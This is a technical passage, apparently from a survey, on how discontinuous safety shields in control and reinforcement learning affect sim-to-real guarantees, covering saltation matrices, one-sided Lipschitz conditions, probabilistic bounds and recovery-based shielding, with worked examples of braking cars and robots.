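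The paper's other design multiplies the whole barrier condition by a factor that fades from 1 near the boundary to 0 at h = δ. The same robot is a counterexample to Smaili and Berkane's claim that this filter is locally Lipschitz. Multiplying an inequality by a positive number does not weaken it, so the condition applies in full whenever the factor is positive. At 0.5 metres the robot may drive at 1 m/s, but slightly closer it is limited to 0.5 m/s. The jump disappears if the nominal action already meets the barrier condition at h = δ, which in this example requires a sensing range of at least one metre.

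The penalty design has an advantage for machines that cannot change velocity instantly, such as drones. Their controllers have to track the filtered velocity, and they can anticipate its changes if the filter is differentiable. In the paper's simulations, controllers that could not anticipate these changes needed considerably higher gains to track comparably well, and those gains amplified disturbances.

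### Limits on change over time

Other designs limit how fast the action changes along a trajectory. *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions*, by Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), passes the command through a low-pass filter, which responds gradually, and treats the resulting action as an extra state variable. Barrier conditions apply to the system and the low-pass filter together. Additional conditions keep the action within its limits and slow its change as it approaches either limit.

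The title refers to Lipschitz continuity in time. The theorem bounds how fast the action changes along one trajectory, but not L_π, and it assumes that a Lipschitz command to the low-pass filter exists.

The design still delays the separation of two trajectories. Suppose two cars start with the same acceleration, and the conditions let each car's acceleration move towards either limit at a rate of at most 1 per second times the remaining distance to that limit. After t seconds, their accelerations differ by at most 2(1 − e^(−t)). After 0.1 seconds, their velocities have separated by less than 0.01 m/s, compared with 0.2 m/s for the switching shield. But these bounds do not shrink when the cars start closer together, so they do not give a finite L_cl if the command itself jumps.

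A shield that changes the action more slowly also has to intervene earlier. If a car at 10 m/s goes from full acceleration to full braking at the fastest permitted rate, the point where it would come to rest moves forward by about 20 metres during the change, so the shield has to start braking that much sooner.

Liu and colleagues simulated a vehicle driving around a circular obstacle. Their filter produced smoother steering than an ordinary higher-order barrier filter. Adding a penalty on changes between successive actions smoothed the steering very little, and it left the optimisation problem without a solution when the initial heading was 15 degrees.

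Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) build limits on change into discrete shields in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*. Their shields limit the first, second and third differences of successive positions, which give speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The synthesis algorithm treats control as a game against an environment that chooses the disturbances, and permits every action after which the controller can still meet all the limits forever. A jerk limit therefore applies to the shield's own interventions, so the shield cannot switch from full acceleration to full braking in one step.

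A limit on the k-th difference involves k + 1 successive positions. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield storing the last k positions is always sufficient, and that for some limits no shorter memory works. Longer histories make synthesis slow, so their best algorithm solves for the speed limit first and discards unsafe histories before it considers acceleration and jerk. On a 540-by-120 grid with limits up to the fourth difference, it finished in 24 seconds, while the two simpler algorithms exceeded the 60-second time limit. With a higher top speed on the same grid, all three exceeded it.

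In simulations, shields with limits on higher differences kept vehicles to lower speeds and gentler turns. As with Liu and colleagues' filter, these limits apply along one trajectory, so two vehicles in neighbouring positions can still receive different actions, especially if their histories differ. These limits are more useful for the bound on cascade systems described earlier, which depends on how much the commands change over time instead of on L_π.

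### The width of the layer

Any policy that changes its action by Δu across a layer of width w has a Lipschitz constant of at least Δu/w, because two states on opposite sides of the layer are w apart and their actions differ by Δu. Only a straight ramp achieves this minimum. The cubic fade is steeper in the middle, where its slope is 1.5Δu/w if the correction is constant.

For the car's original barrier filter, Δu is 2 m/s² and the layer is 2v/α metres wide. The table shows the effect of α at 10 m/s. The velocity gap is the difference in speed between two cars in the layer that start one millimetre apart at the same speed, after each holds its acceleration for 0.1 seconds. The last column gives the position where a car starting from rest 100 metres from the wall begins to ease off.

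| α (per second) | Layer width | Slope (m/s² per metre) | Velocity gap (mm/s) | Car eases off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 m | 0.01 | 0.001 | 8.6 m |
| 1 | 20 m | 0.1 | 0.01 | 41 m |
| 10 | 2 m | 1 | 0.1 | 49 m |
| 20,000 | 1 mm | 2,000 | 200 | 50 m |

The one-millimetre layer is technically continuous, but it has the same 0.2 m/s velocity gap as the switching shield. A car that makes a decision about once every metre will almost always pass over the layer without applying any of the intermediate accelerations. At the other extreme, α = 0.1 gives a very gentle slope, but the filter starts to hold the car back after less than a tenth of the distance.

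The layer also has to be wide in every direction of the state space. With α = 1 it is 20 metres wide in position, but at 50 metres from the wall it covers only speeds between 8.2 and 10 m/s. Across that range, the acceleration changes by an average of 1.1 m/s² for each metre per second, and this slope affects the Lipschitz constant more than the slope in position does. The sign of the slope is favourable because a faster car accelerates less, but the product bound does not depend on the sign.

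A filter with a wide layer still needs a margin against model error. If the real brakes deliver 0.9 m/s² instead of 1, the car with α = 1 eases off at 41 metres but still hits the wall, because the filter requires full braking at the edge of the safe set and the real car cannot brake that hard.

A designer can also lower Δu/w by reducing Δu. If the nominal policy coasts near the wall instead of accelerating, the filter has to change the acceleration by only 1 m/s², which halves the minimum constant for the same width. If the nominal policy already brakes as the barrier condition requires, the filter leaves the action unchanged, and L_π is the nominal policy's constant.

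## Sensitivity bounds for trajectories that cross a switch

A continuous filter needs room to change the action gradually, and some actuators, such as gears, cannot change gradually. If the jump stays, a transfer bound has to follow the model's trajectory and account for each switch where it happens.

### Error tubes that stay clear of the surface

A policy that jumps can still be Lipschitz within each region where it does not switch. Let L be the closed-loop constant of the region that contains the model's state z(k). The recursion e(k+1) ≤ L e(k) + ε holds as long as the machine is in the same region. The machine is somewhere within e(k) of z(k), so it is enough to check at every step that

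e(k) < the distance from z(k) to the switching surface.

The balls of radius e(k) around the model's successive states form an error tube. If the tube does not intersect the surface, the bound is as good as it would be for a continuous policy.

Once the tube touches the switching surface, no local Lipschitz constant can replace L, because every ball around a point on the surface contains pairs of states on opposite sides, and no finite constant holds for all such pairs.

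In discrete time, a trajectory can step from one side of the surface to the other without its tube touching the surface. In the car example, the shield compares p + v²/2 + 2τv + τ² with P, and at 10 m/s each further interval of acceleration reduces the remaining margin by about 2.03 metres. If the position is uncertain by 1 cm and the velocity by 1 cm/s, the margin is uncertain by about 11 cm, nearly all of it from the velocity. The check therefore fails if the margin is within 11 cm of zero at the last decision to accelerate or the first decision to brake. With randomly placed decision points, that happens on about one trip in nine.

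The check works well for the car whose real brakes deliver 0.9 m/s² instead of 1. The model is exact while the car accelerates, so the tube has zero width at the switch, and the real and modelled cars start to brake at the same decision. The velocity gap then grows by 0.01 m/s per interval. After 100 intervals the bound gives a velocity gap of 1 m/s and a position gap of 5 metres, which are the true values. The bound is this precise because it treats position and velocity separately. A single Euclidean norm would allow a gap of about 29.

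This method requires the model's trajectory, the model error, the position of the switching surface and the Lipschitz constant for each region. Until the tube touches the surface, a long horizon is no harder to handle than it is for a continuous policy. After that, the calculation can continue with one tube for each action, but the number of tubes may double at every contact.

The check also certifies single trajectories more easily than ranges of starts. Suppose a connected range contains some starts from which the car brakes at the 90th decision and others from which it brakes at the 91st. The margin at the 90th decision varies continuously with the start, so it is zero for some start in between. For that start, no tube of positive width passes the check.

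*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad, 2025) uses a similarly local argument in a safety filter for a flexible aircraft wing. The filter interpolates between actions already certified as safe and guarantees the constraints only for states near the training data. Interpolation relies on nearby states having similar safe actions, so it could fail where neighbouring states require steering in opposite directions.

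### How a switch changes a small gap

In continuous time, a trajectory that crosses the switching surface has to pass through it, so the tube around the trajectory always touches the surface. But the switch often adds little to the distance between two neighbouring trajectories, because they switch at almost the same moment.

Suppose the model's trajectory reaches the surface with velocity F⁻ and leaves it with velocity F⁺. "Velocity" here means the rate of change of the whole state, so for the accelerating car it is (v, 1). Let n be a vector perpendicular to the surface that points in the direction of crossing, and let a second trajectory start at a small offset δ from the first.

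1. The second trajectory approaches the surface at the rate nᵀF⁻, so it arrives later by Δt = −nᵀδ/(nᵀF⁻). A negative value means that it arrives first.
2. During this interval one trajectory has already switched and the other has not. The gap changes by (F⁻ − F⁺)Δt.
3. Once both have switched, the gap is Sδ, where S = I + (F⁺ − F⁻)nᵀ/(nᵀF⁻).

S is called the saltation matrix. Kong, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Saltation Matrices*, derive a more general version that also covers sudden changes in the state, as when a robot's foot hits the ground and its downward velocity drops to zero. If a clock triggers the switch and the state does not jump, S is the identity, because both trajectories switch at the same time. A shield switches in response to the state, so the two trajectories can switch at different times and S need not be the identity.

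For the car, F⁻ = (v, 1) and F⁺ = (v, −1). The surface p + v²/2 = P has the normal n = (1, v), so nᵀF⁻ = 2v and

S = [[1, 0], [−1/v, 0]].

The second column is zero, so a difference in velocity disappears at the switch. A car that is faster by δv reaches the surface δv/2 seconds earlier. In that time it brakes while the other car still accelerates, which removes the difference of δv. A difference in position δp remains and adds a velocity difference of −δp/v. The car in front is then slower, so the position gap closes just as the cars stop at the wall.

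In the Euclidean norm, S can magnify a gap by at most √(1 + 1/v²). This bound is 1.12 at 2 m/s, the top speed of a car that starts from rest 4 metres from the wall. It is about 10 at 0.1 m/s, the top speed of a car that starts from rest one centimetre from the wall, and it grows without limit as v approaches zero.

At 10 m/s in continuous time, a gap of one millimetre makes the rear car brake 0.05 milliseconds after the front car, which produces a velocity difference of 0.1 mm/s. With a sampled shield that decides every 0.1 seconds, the rear car brakes either at the same decision as the front car or a whole interval later, however close the cars are. The delay of one interval produces a velocity difference of 200 mm/s.

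When a trajectory crosses a switch during a simulator's time step, Kong and colleagues split the step at the crossing and insert S between the two parts. This is correct for a switch that happens partway through the step, such as a foot touching the ground, but wrong for a shield that can switch only at its decisions. The continuous-time result is still useful for such a shield if sampling is fast, because switching up to 0.1 seconds early or late changes the car's velocity by at most 0.2 m/s, and this limit shrinks in proportion to the sampling interval.

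### Crossing, sliding, splitting and grazing

The matrix applies when the trajectory crosses the surface transversally, meaning at a nonzero angle. In other cases, the behavior depends on the velocities on the two sides of the surface.

| Behaviour | Velocity on the near side | Velocity on the far side | Effect on a small gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | Towards the surface | Away from it | Changes by the factor S |
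| Sliding | Towards the surface | Back towards it | The part perpendicular to the surface vanishes |
| Splitting | Away from the surface | Away from it | Grows to a size that does not depend on the initial gap |
| Grazing | Parallel to the surface | Any | Can grow to the order of its square root |

Sliding is an idealised form of chattering. Suppose the real brakes deliver 1.1 m/s² and the shield can start or stop overriding at any moment. Braking moves the resting point that the shield calculates, p + v²/2, away from the wall, so the shield lets the car accelerate, which returns the car to the surface. A. F. Filippov's standard convention lets the velocity on the surface be any weighted average of the velocities on the two sides. The car then follows the average that keeps it on the surface, accelerating about 5% of the time, slowing down at 1 m/s² overall and stopping at the wall.

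With brakes of 0.9 m/s², the car crosses the surface and hits the wall. An exact model is on the borderline between crossing and sliding, because braking at 1 m/s² moves the car along the surface. An arbitrarily small error in the brakes can therefore change a crossing into a slide. The gap does not jump when this happens, because the sliding car has the same S as the exact model, and S for the weaker brakes is close to it, at [[1, 0], [−0.95/v, 0.05]].

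The robot that turned left or right at a junction is an example of splitting. No bound can keep two such trajectories together.

Grazing is less severe but still rules out a Lipschitz constant. For example, a robot drives in a straight line at 1 m/s, and a shield halves its speed inside a circular zone of radius one metre. If the path only touches the edge of the zone, the robot does not slow down. If the path is a millimetre further in, about 9 cm of it lies inside the zone, and the robot ends up about 9 cm behind where it would have been on the first path. If the path is only a thousandth of a millimetre further in, the lag is 2.8 mm. The lag tends to zero as the offset shrinks, but the ratio of lag to offset rises from about 90 to 2,800 between these two cases.

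Kong and colleagues also note that the matrix is a first-order approximation and assumes that neighbouring trajectories go through the same sequence of switches. The sequence can differ where two surfaces meet, for instance where two obstacles trigger separate overrides. Burden, Sastry and colleagues (2014) prove in *Event-Selected Vector Field Discontinuities Yield Piecewise-Differentiable Flows* that, even at such an intersection, the state at a later time is a Lipschitz function of the starting state if the velocities on all sides cross every surface in the same direction at more than some minimum rate.

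They also prove that small errors in the velocities or in the position of the surfaces change the trajectories only slightly. This covers a wrong model and a learned shield whose surface is in the wrong place. The theorem guarantees that sufficiently small errors keep the trajectories within a chosen tolerance, but it doesn't specify how small the errors must be. It also doesn't apply to the exact car, whose braking velocity runs along the surface.

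### Bounds over many switches

Burden, Libby and Coogan (2018), in *On contraction analysis for hybrid systems*, use the saltation matrix to bound the distance between any two trajectories, not just very close ones. Suppose the distance between nearby trajectories grows at an exponential rate of at most c between switches, and no saltation matrix magnifies it by more than a factor of K ≥ 1. They join the two starting states by a path and follow the trajectory from every point on it. Each small piece of the path stretches by at most a factor of e^(ct)K^N in time t, where N is the largest possible number of switches, so the distance between the two trajectories grows by at most the same factor.

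The same factor limits the effect of model error. If the machine's velocity differs from the model's by at most ε, the error at each instant adds a small gap, which later switches can magnify. When c is zero, the gap after time t is at most εtK^N.

This bound is useful for a few switches but becomes loose as they accumulate. With K = 1.12, it allows the error to grow by a factor of about 3 over ten switches and more than 80,000 over a hundred. For the bound to remain useful over a long horizon, the error must shrink enough between switches to offset the factor K. If it shrinks exponentially at a rate of 1 per second, switches at least 0.12 seconds apart are enough. An engineer therefore needs to know a minimum time between switches as well as K and c. A chattering shield has no useful minimum, and the theorem excludes grazing and sliding.

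Burden and colleagues also show that K is at least 1 for a switch that leaves the state unchanged, if the same norm applies on both sides. This is because two trajectories separated by a gap parallel to the surface switch at the same time, which leaves the gap unchanged. In the Euclidean norm, K equals 1 only if the jump in velocity points in the opposite direction to n, so that the switch slows the crossing and changes nothing else. The car's jump is (0, −2), which is not parallel to (1, v), so its K is above 1.

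Designers can use S to choose between trajectories. Kong and colleagues describe work on two-legged robots that adds the norm of the saltation matrix to the cost the controller minimises. This favours steps on which the foot's impact magnifies errors less.

### One-sided Lipschitz conditions

A Lipschitz constant limits how much two velocities differ. For a transfer bound, what matters is only whether that difference pushes the trajectories apart. A one-sided Lipschitz condition limits just this part. It requires a number ℓ, possibly negative, such that for all states x and y

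(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≤ ℓ‖x − y‖².

The left-hand side is half the rate at which the squared distance changes. The distance between two trajectories therefore grows at an exponential rate of at most ℓ. If the machine's velocity differs from the model's by up to ε, the gap between their trajectories after time t is at most ε(e^(ℓt) − 1)/ℓ. For ℓ = 0 the bound becomes εt, and for negative ℓ the gap never exceeds ε/|ℓ|.

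The simplest example with a jump is a relay that moves a state x at the rate −sign(x), so x falls at 1 m/s when positive and rises at 1 m/s when negative. Two states on opposite sides of zero approach each other, and two on the same side keep their distance until one reaches zero. The condition therefore holds with ℓ = 0, although no ordinary Lipschitz constant exists. If the sign is reversed, states on opposite sides of zero move apart at 2 m/s even when they start almost together, so no ℓ satisfies the condition.

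A sampled relay overshoots, so with a decision every 0.1 seconds, states 1 mm on either side of zero swap sides and end up nearly 20 cm apart. The one-sided condition still gives a usable bound. In one step of length τ, the squared gap changes by 2τ(F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) + τ²‖F(x) − F(y)‖². The first term is not positive when ℓ = 0, so if velocities never differ by more than J, the gap after time t is at most √(e₀² + tτJ²), where e₀ is the initial gap. For two relays that start almost together, J is 2, and the bound after 10 seconds is 2 metres for τ = 0.1 and 20 cm for τ = 0.001. The bound is loose, because the true gap stays below 2τ, but it shrinks with faster sampling.

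The tutorial *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* (2009) uses a version of the condition to prove that a system has exactly one Filippov solution from each initial state. *Discontinuous integro-differential equations and sliding mode control* (2025) calls the condition rather conservative and gives separate uniqueness theorems for sliding and for crossing. *On the existence, uniqueness and nature of Caratheodory and Filippov solutions* (2012) gives sharper conditions for systems with two affine regions. These sharper theorems establish only uniqueness, so they do not replace a one-sided constant in a transfer bound.

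A related approach replaces the jump with a steep continuous transition in a thin layer, bounds how much the distance between trajectories grows there, and then shrinks the layer's width to zero. *Contraction analysis of switched Filippov systems via regularization* (2015) applies it to systems with two regions, including those whose trajectories slide along the switching surface. All trajectories converge if the dynamics in each region bring them together and the jump points directly opposite the surface normal. *Contraction Analysis of Filippov Solutions in Multi-Modal Piecewise Smooth Systems* (2025) extends the method to several surfaces. L_π grows without limit as the layer narrows, but the bound does not get worse, because the steep change pushes trajectories together.

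### When an override brings trajectories together

An engineer usually cannot make the jump point directly opposite to n, because the actuator pushes the state in a fixed direction. A different norm can often solve this problem. Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + bu, where b is the direction in which the input pushes. On the far side of a flat surface, the shield lowers the input by Δ > 0, so the velocity jumps by −Δb. We can measure the size of a gap z by √(zᵀMz), where M is a symmetric positive definite matrix.

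Suppose x is on the override side and y is on the other. In the new norm, the jump adds −Δ(x − y)ᵀMb to half the rate of change of the squared distance between them. If Mb = n, this term equals −Δnᵀ(x − y). Since x is further along n than y, the product nᵀ(x − y) is positive, so the jump pulls the two trajectories together.

Such an M exists exactly when nᵀb is positive. It has to be positive because bᵀMb = nᵀb, and the left-hand side is the squared size of b. Conversely, if nᵀb is positive, then

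M = nnᵀ/(nᵀb) + c(I − bbᵀ/‖b‖²)

has the required properties for any c > 0.

A positive nᵀb means that lowering the input immediately slows the system's movement into the override region, as a braking shield should. The car's input acts on velocity, so b = (0, 1) and nᵀb = v, which is positive whenever the car is moving forward. A cruder shield that always brakes beyond the 50-metre mark has n = (1, 0), so nᵀb is zero and no suitable norm exists, although the shield's saltation matrix, [[1, 0], [−2/v, 1]], is still finite.

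For the car, choosing c = 1/v and multiplying M by v gives a squared gap of

δp² + (δp + vδv)².

The first term is the squared gap in position, and the second is, to first order, the squared gap in resting point. At the switch, the position gap stays the same and the resting-point gap falls to zero, so the switch never increases the gap between trajectories in this norm.

The drift f(x), the part of the motion that does not depend on the input, can still separate trajectories. For the car, drift is the change in position due to velocity, and it makes the gap grow at a rate of up to 1/v, which is at most 0.1 per second at 10 m/s and 0.5 per second at 2 m/s. The override cannot remove this growth, which would occur even without a switch.

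The car's switching surface is curved. Its normal, (1, v), turns as the speed changes, so a norm that fits one speed does not quite fit another. Changing coordinates to make the surface flat does not help, because the direction b then varies with speed instead. The weights can follow the current speed, but their change then affects the growth rate, which rises to about 2.1/v under full acceleration and falls to 0.2/v under full braking. Accelerating from 1 to 10 m/s could multiply a gap by at most 120. From a standstill the bound is infinite, because the norm breaks down at v = 0.

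A curved boundary causes no problem when the input can push in every direction and the safe set is convex. Mestres and colleagues describe projected systems, in which the controller removes any outward part of the velocity at the edge of the set. The resulting jump in velocity points straight inward at every point on the boundary. Because the set is convex, the jump never points away from another state in it, so the Euclidean norm works along the whole boundary.

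This method requires the direction of the jump, the normal along the relevant part of the surface, and the drift's growth rate. The bound does not depend on the number of switches, so it holds even for chattering and sliding. Over a long horizon, it is useful only if the drift keeps ℓ at or below zero.

### Random distance from the surface

A model and a machine that are a small distance apart choose different pieces of the policy only if the surface passes between them. If the model's state is random, this may be unlikely. Suppose that at every step the model's chance of being within δ of the surface is at most Cδ. This is a margin condition. Let L be the largest closed-loop constant of any single region, and calculate e(k) from the usual recursion. As long as the two have used the same piece so far, their gap is at most e(k), so they disagree for the first time at step k with probability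 at most Ce(k). Over T decisions,

chance of any disagreement ≤ C(e(0) + e(1) + … + e(T−1)).

If the override is always active in both the machine and the model or in neither, their states differ by at most e(T) after T steps. The machine's chance of leaving the safe set is therefore at most the model's chance of leaving the set shrunk by e(T), plus the sum over all steps of the chance that the override is active in only one of them.

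The table gives the sum for C = 1 per metre and a model error of a hundredth of a millimetre per step.

| L | 50 decisions | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 5% | No guarantee |
| 1.1 | 11% | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Even with a contracting policy, the chance of disagreement grows with the number of decisions, because the switching surface could fall between the two trajectories at any of them.

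The value of C depends on the source of the randomness. If each step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, the peak of the Gaussian density gives C = 0.8/σ for a flat surface. A C of 1 per metre would therefore require noise of 80 cm per step. With noise of 1 cm, every figure in the table would be 80 times larger. A random starting state also spreads the trajectories out, but a shield can undo this spread. If the nominal policy keeps pushing the system towards the boundary, the shield holds it close to the switching surface, so C is large when the shield is most active.

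*Smoothed Online Learning for Prediction in Piecewise Affine Systems* (Block, Simchowitz and Tedrake, 2023) uses the same kind of condition to learn systems that follow a different affine rule in each region, when both the rules and the boundaries are unknown. Without randomness, an adversary can keep placing the state where the boundary could still lie, and the total squared error over T predictions is then at least T/2 on average. If the margin condition holds for flat surfaces in every direction, the average excess error tends to zero as T grows. The condition limits how likely the state is to be near a boundary, but the system may still switch at almost every step.

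Block and colleagues also bound the error of predictions several steps ahead. The bound grows only polynomially with the number of steps, but it relies on the strong assumption that there is a known weighted norm in which no region's rule makes gaps grow (L = 1 in the table). The theorem also considers only plans that fix the inputs in advance, possibly at random, without reacting to the state. It therefore does not directly cover a shield, although a shielded system with affine pieces has the same mathematical form once the policy is part of the dynamics.

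### Adding noise to the action

Noise can also remove the dependence on L_π from a guarantee about reward. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) studies policies that learn to copy an expert. The usual bound on the reward lost through imperfect copying requires Q, the expected future reward as a function of the current state and action, to be Lipschitz. The standard theorem guarantees this only if γL_p(1 + L_π) < 1, where γ is the discount factor and L_p is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, and a policy with jumps cannot meet this condition.

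Maran and colleagues add random noise to the actions of both policies. The average of Q over the noise is smooth even if Q is not, because shifting a bell curve slightly changes the average only slightly. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the reward lost is at most

Q_max/(σ(1 − γ)) × the average distance between the two policies' intended actions,

where Q_max is the largest absolute value of Q. Neither the policy nor the environment has to be continuous.

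The theorem compares two policies in the same environment, so it applies to a learned shield and an ideal one that switch at slightly different places, but not to an error in the model of the dynamics. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and σ is 0.1, the factor in front is 100,000. If the shields' actions differ by 2 whenever they disagree, they can disagree on only about five steps in a million for the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 1, out of a possible total of 100. The bound is finite, but with a long effective horizon it guarantees a small loss only if the learned shield matches the ideal one almost perfectly.

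The noise also changes the policy, so the theorem describes the reward of the noisy policy. Maran and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on a simulated pendulum, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker. They found no significant drop in reward in at least seven of the nine combinations, even with noise almost as large as half the range of actions. Those tests measured average reward, not violations of a safety limit.

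Noise added after the safety check can turn an approved action into an unsafe one, and because Gaussian noise is unbounded, the check cannot allow for the worst case. If the noise comes before the check, the shield can still guarantee safety, but its override makes the applied action discontinuous again, so the smoothing theorem no longer covers it.

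## Guarantees that hold whatever the controller does

A discontinuity in the policy cannot invalidate a proof that doesn't compare the policy's actions in different states. Such a proof can be constructed by analyzing each trajectory on its own, bounding the model error separately for each action, comparing probabilities instead of distances, or computing every reachable state.

### The invariance proof

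Bastani's induction for the switching shield considers one trajectory at a time. If the system starts in the invariant set, it visits only recoverable states, because every action either passes the test or follows a backup route already known to be safe. Each step involves only a state and its successor, so the proof does not use L_π and would still hold if a person with a joystick replaced the nominal policy.

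The test may also reject safe actions, because the proof only requires that an action never passes if it leads to an unrecoverable state. Bastani points out that a shield can put a time limit on the test and treat an unfinished test as a failure.

The guarantee depends on assumptions about the backup policy and the model rather than the controller. Bastani's example is the cart-pole, a cart that has to balance an upright pole. The pole can in theory stand still, but the slightest push topples it, so the motionless state alone is useless as an invariant set on a real machine. Bastani therefore adds a linear feedback controller and computes a region around the upright position that this controller never leaves. The computation requires polynomial dynamics, which the cart-pole does not have, so Bastani approximates its equations and the guarantee is no longer strict. The part of the backup policy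 that steers the system back into this region can be another neural network, because the shield simulates it at every decision.

The induction also works with an inexact model if "recoverable" means recoverable despite every one-step error of size up to ε. The error in the tested trajectory depends on L_b, the closed-loop constant under the backup policy, not on L_π. However, ε must bound the one-step error for every action the nominal policy might choose.

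A shield that assumes the car's brakes deliver 0.9 m/s² is safe whenever the real brakes are at least that strong. If they deliver 1.1 m/s², the shield makes a car travelling at 10 m/s brake about ten metres too early.

### Recovery with a learned, random model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli adapt the induction to systems with unknown dynamics and random disturbances. At step t, the shield considers a plan of one nominal action followed by N backup actions. It approves the plan if, with probability at least 1 − ε_t, the plan keeps the system safe and brings it into the invariant set.

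A nominal action is always the first action of an approved plan. A backup action either continues the most recently approved plan or keeps the system in the invariant set. A violation can therefore happen only if some approved plan fails. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, which is called the union bound, so

chance of a violation ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + … + ε_T.

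The plans need not be independent, and the nominal policy can be arbitrary. In an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Goodall and Belardinelli set ε_t to one in ten thousand. Over 1,000 steps the sum is 0.1, so the theorem guarantees safety with at least 90% probability. For an endless run, the tolerances must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. They suggest a schedule proportional to 1/(t + 1)². With a total risk of 1%, this leaves a tolerance of about one in a billion at step 1,000.

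Such small tolerances are practical because the shield does not estimate them by trial runs. The Gaussian process predicts a mean and a spread for each step of the plan, and the shield checks whether an ellipsoid around each mean fits inside the safe set and whether the last one fits inside the invariant set. A smaller tolerance only makes the ellipsoids larger. By the formula that Goodall and Belardinelli quote for sampling, a tolerance of one in 100,000 would take about 460,000 simulated plans per decision at 99% confidence. (The paper prints 46,000.)

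However, the ellipsoids are slightly too small for the theorem. They are sized so that a single Gaussian variable crosses a single limit with probability ε_t, but a plan has many steps and often several limits. With 100 steps and two limits at each, the chance of crossing at least one could be up to 200 times ε_t. For a tolerance of one in 100,000, correcting this would only require extending the ellipsoids from 4.3 to 5.3 standard deviations.

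The theorem that justifies the ellipsoid check assumes that the dynamics and the backup policy are Lipschitz, that the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and that the true distribution of future states is close to Gaussian. The second assumption failed early in training, when the shielded system violated its limits. By the end of training, Goodall and Belardinelli measured no violations in any of ten simulated tasks.

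### Error bounds for each action

A Gaussian process generalises across actions as well as states. If the machine has only finitely many inputs, a designer can instead measure the model error for each input separately. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, do this for the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator with random noise. Their simulation-gap function γ(x, u) is an upper bound on the difference between the model's next state and the simulator's average next state, for each state x and input u. They construct it in four steps:

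1. Cover the state space with balls of radius r.
2. At the centre of each ball, run the simulator for one step with every input, many times over, and compare the average result with the model's prediction.
3. Fit a function that is at least as large as every measured difference.
4. Add L r to cover the states between the centres, plus an allowance for sampling error.

The constant L limits how fast the model, the simulator's average and the fitted function change with the state for a fixed input. The method needs no constant for changes in the input, because step 2 covers every input. The designer then treats the simulator as the model plus an unknown disturbance of up to γ(x, u), and computes a controller that achieves the task under every such disturbance. The case studies use a controller computed on a grid, whose output can jump from one cell to the next without affecting the bound.

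Sangeerth and colleagues tested the method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. With the controller designed from their earlier gap function, which ignored randomness, 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point ended in a collision. With the new function, none of 1,000 runs did, which puts the collision rate from that starting point below about 0.3% at 95% confidence.

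The paper also states a guarantee of 95.95%, but only for the expected trajectory, which is a weak form of safety when the controller's output can jump. The average trajectory can run down the middle of a lane while every run hits one kerb or the other. It can also go straight through an obstacle that no run touches, if half the runs pass on the left and half on the right. The bound itself applies to the average of a single step from a known state. Extending it to the average of a whole trajectory requires a further argument, because a discontinuous policy's average action can differ greatly from its action at the average state.

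The printed figures do not support the guarantee either. The position gap is about 0.11 metres per step, but the robot can move at most 0.01 metres in a step, which lasts 0.01 seconds. No controller could counteract disturbances that large. Covering the robot's three state variables with balls of the stated radius, 0.017, takes at least 4.9 million balls. With 441 inputs and 1,000 repetitions, that is about two trillion simulator steps, far more than the study's desktop computer could have run in the reported 8.7 hours. The 1,000 collision-free runs are therefore better evidence for the new controller than the certificate.

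### Comparing probabilities instead of distances

Random noise can also hide a model error. Suppose the model predicts that a robot will be at 1.000 metres on average and the real average is 1.001 metres, but noise scatters both the predicted and real positions by several centimetres. Most positions are then almost equally likely under the model and in reality.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If it is η, one can pair samples from the two distributions so that they are exactly equal with probability 1 − η. Let η be the largest such distance between the model's and the machine's next-state distributions for the same state and action. If both systems start in the same state, they take the same action, and their next states are equal with probability at least 1 − η. As long as the states remain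 equal, so do the actions, however discontinuous the policy is. After T steps the two trajectories are still identical with probability at least 1 − Tη, so

|chance of a violation on the machine − chance in the model| ≤ Tη.

Unlike the Wasserstein argument, which pairs states that are merely close, this one does not need L_π.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a model whose mean is off by d, η is about 0.4d/σ when d is much smaller than σ. With d = 0.001 and σ = 0.05, η is about 0.008, and the bound over 50 steps is about 0.4. If the model's chance of a violation is 1%, the machine's chance could be as high as 41%.

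Adding up the distances gives a loose bound, because the errors of successive steps partly overlap. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, gives a tighter one. For this Gaussian shift it is d²/(2σ²) per step, and the divergence between whole trajectories is at most the sum over the steps. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, so the safety probabilities differ by at most √T·d/(2σ). This bound also doesn't depend on the policy's continuity. The table compares the two bounds for d = 0.001.

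| Noise σ | Steps | Tη | √T·d/(2σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | No guarantee | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 50 | No guarantee | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 0 | Any | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Without noise, any model error, however small, makes the two next states different points, so η is 1. Noise lowers η only if it acts in the direction of the model error. If a car's velocity is noisy but its next position follows exactly from its present state and action, an error of half a millimetre in the predicted position makes η equal to 1. Noise in the braking force would help with the weak brakes because it acts in the same direction as the brake error. But even if that noise had a standard deviation of 1 m/s², as large as the braking itself, the better bound for an error of 0.1 m/s² over 100 steps would still be 0.5.

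### Switching to a prior policy

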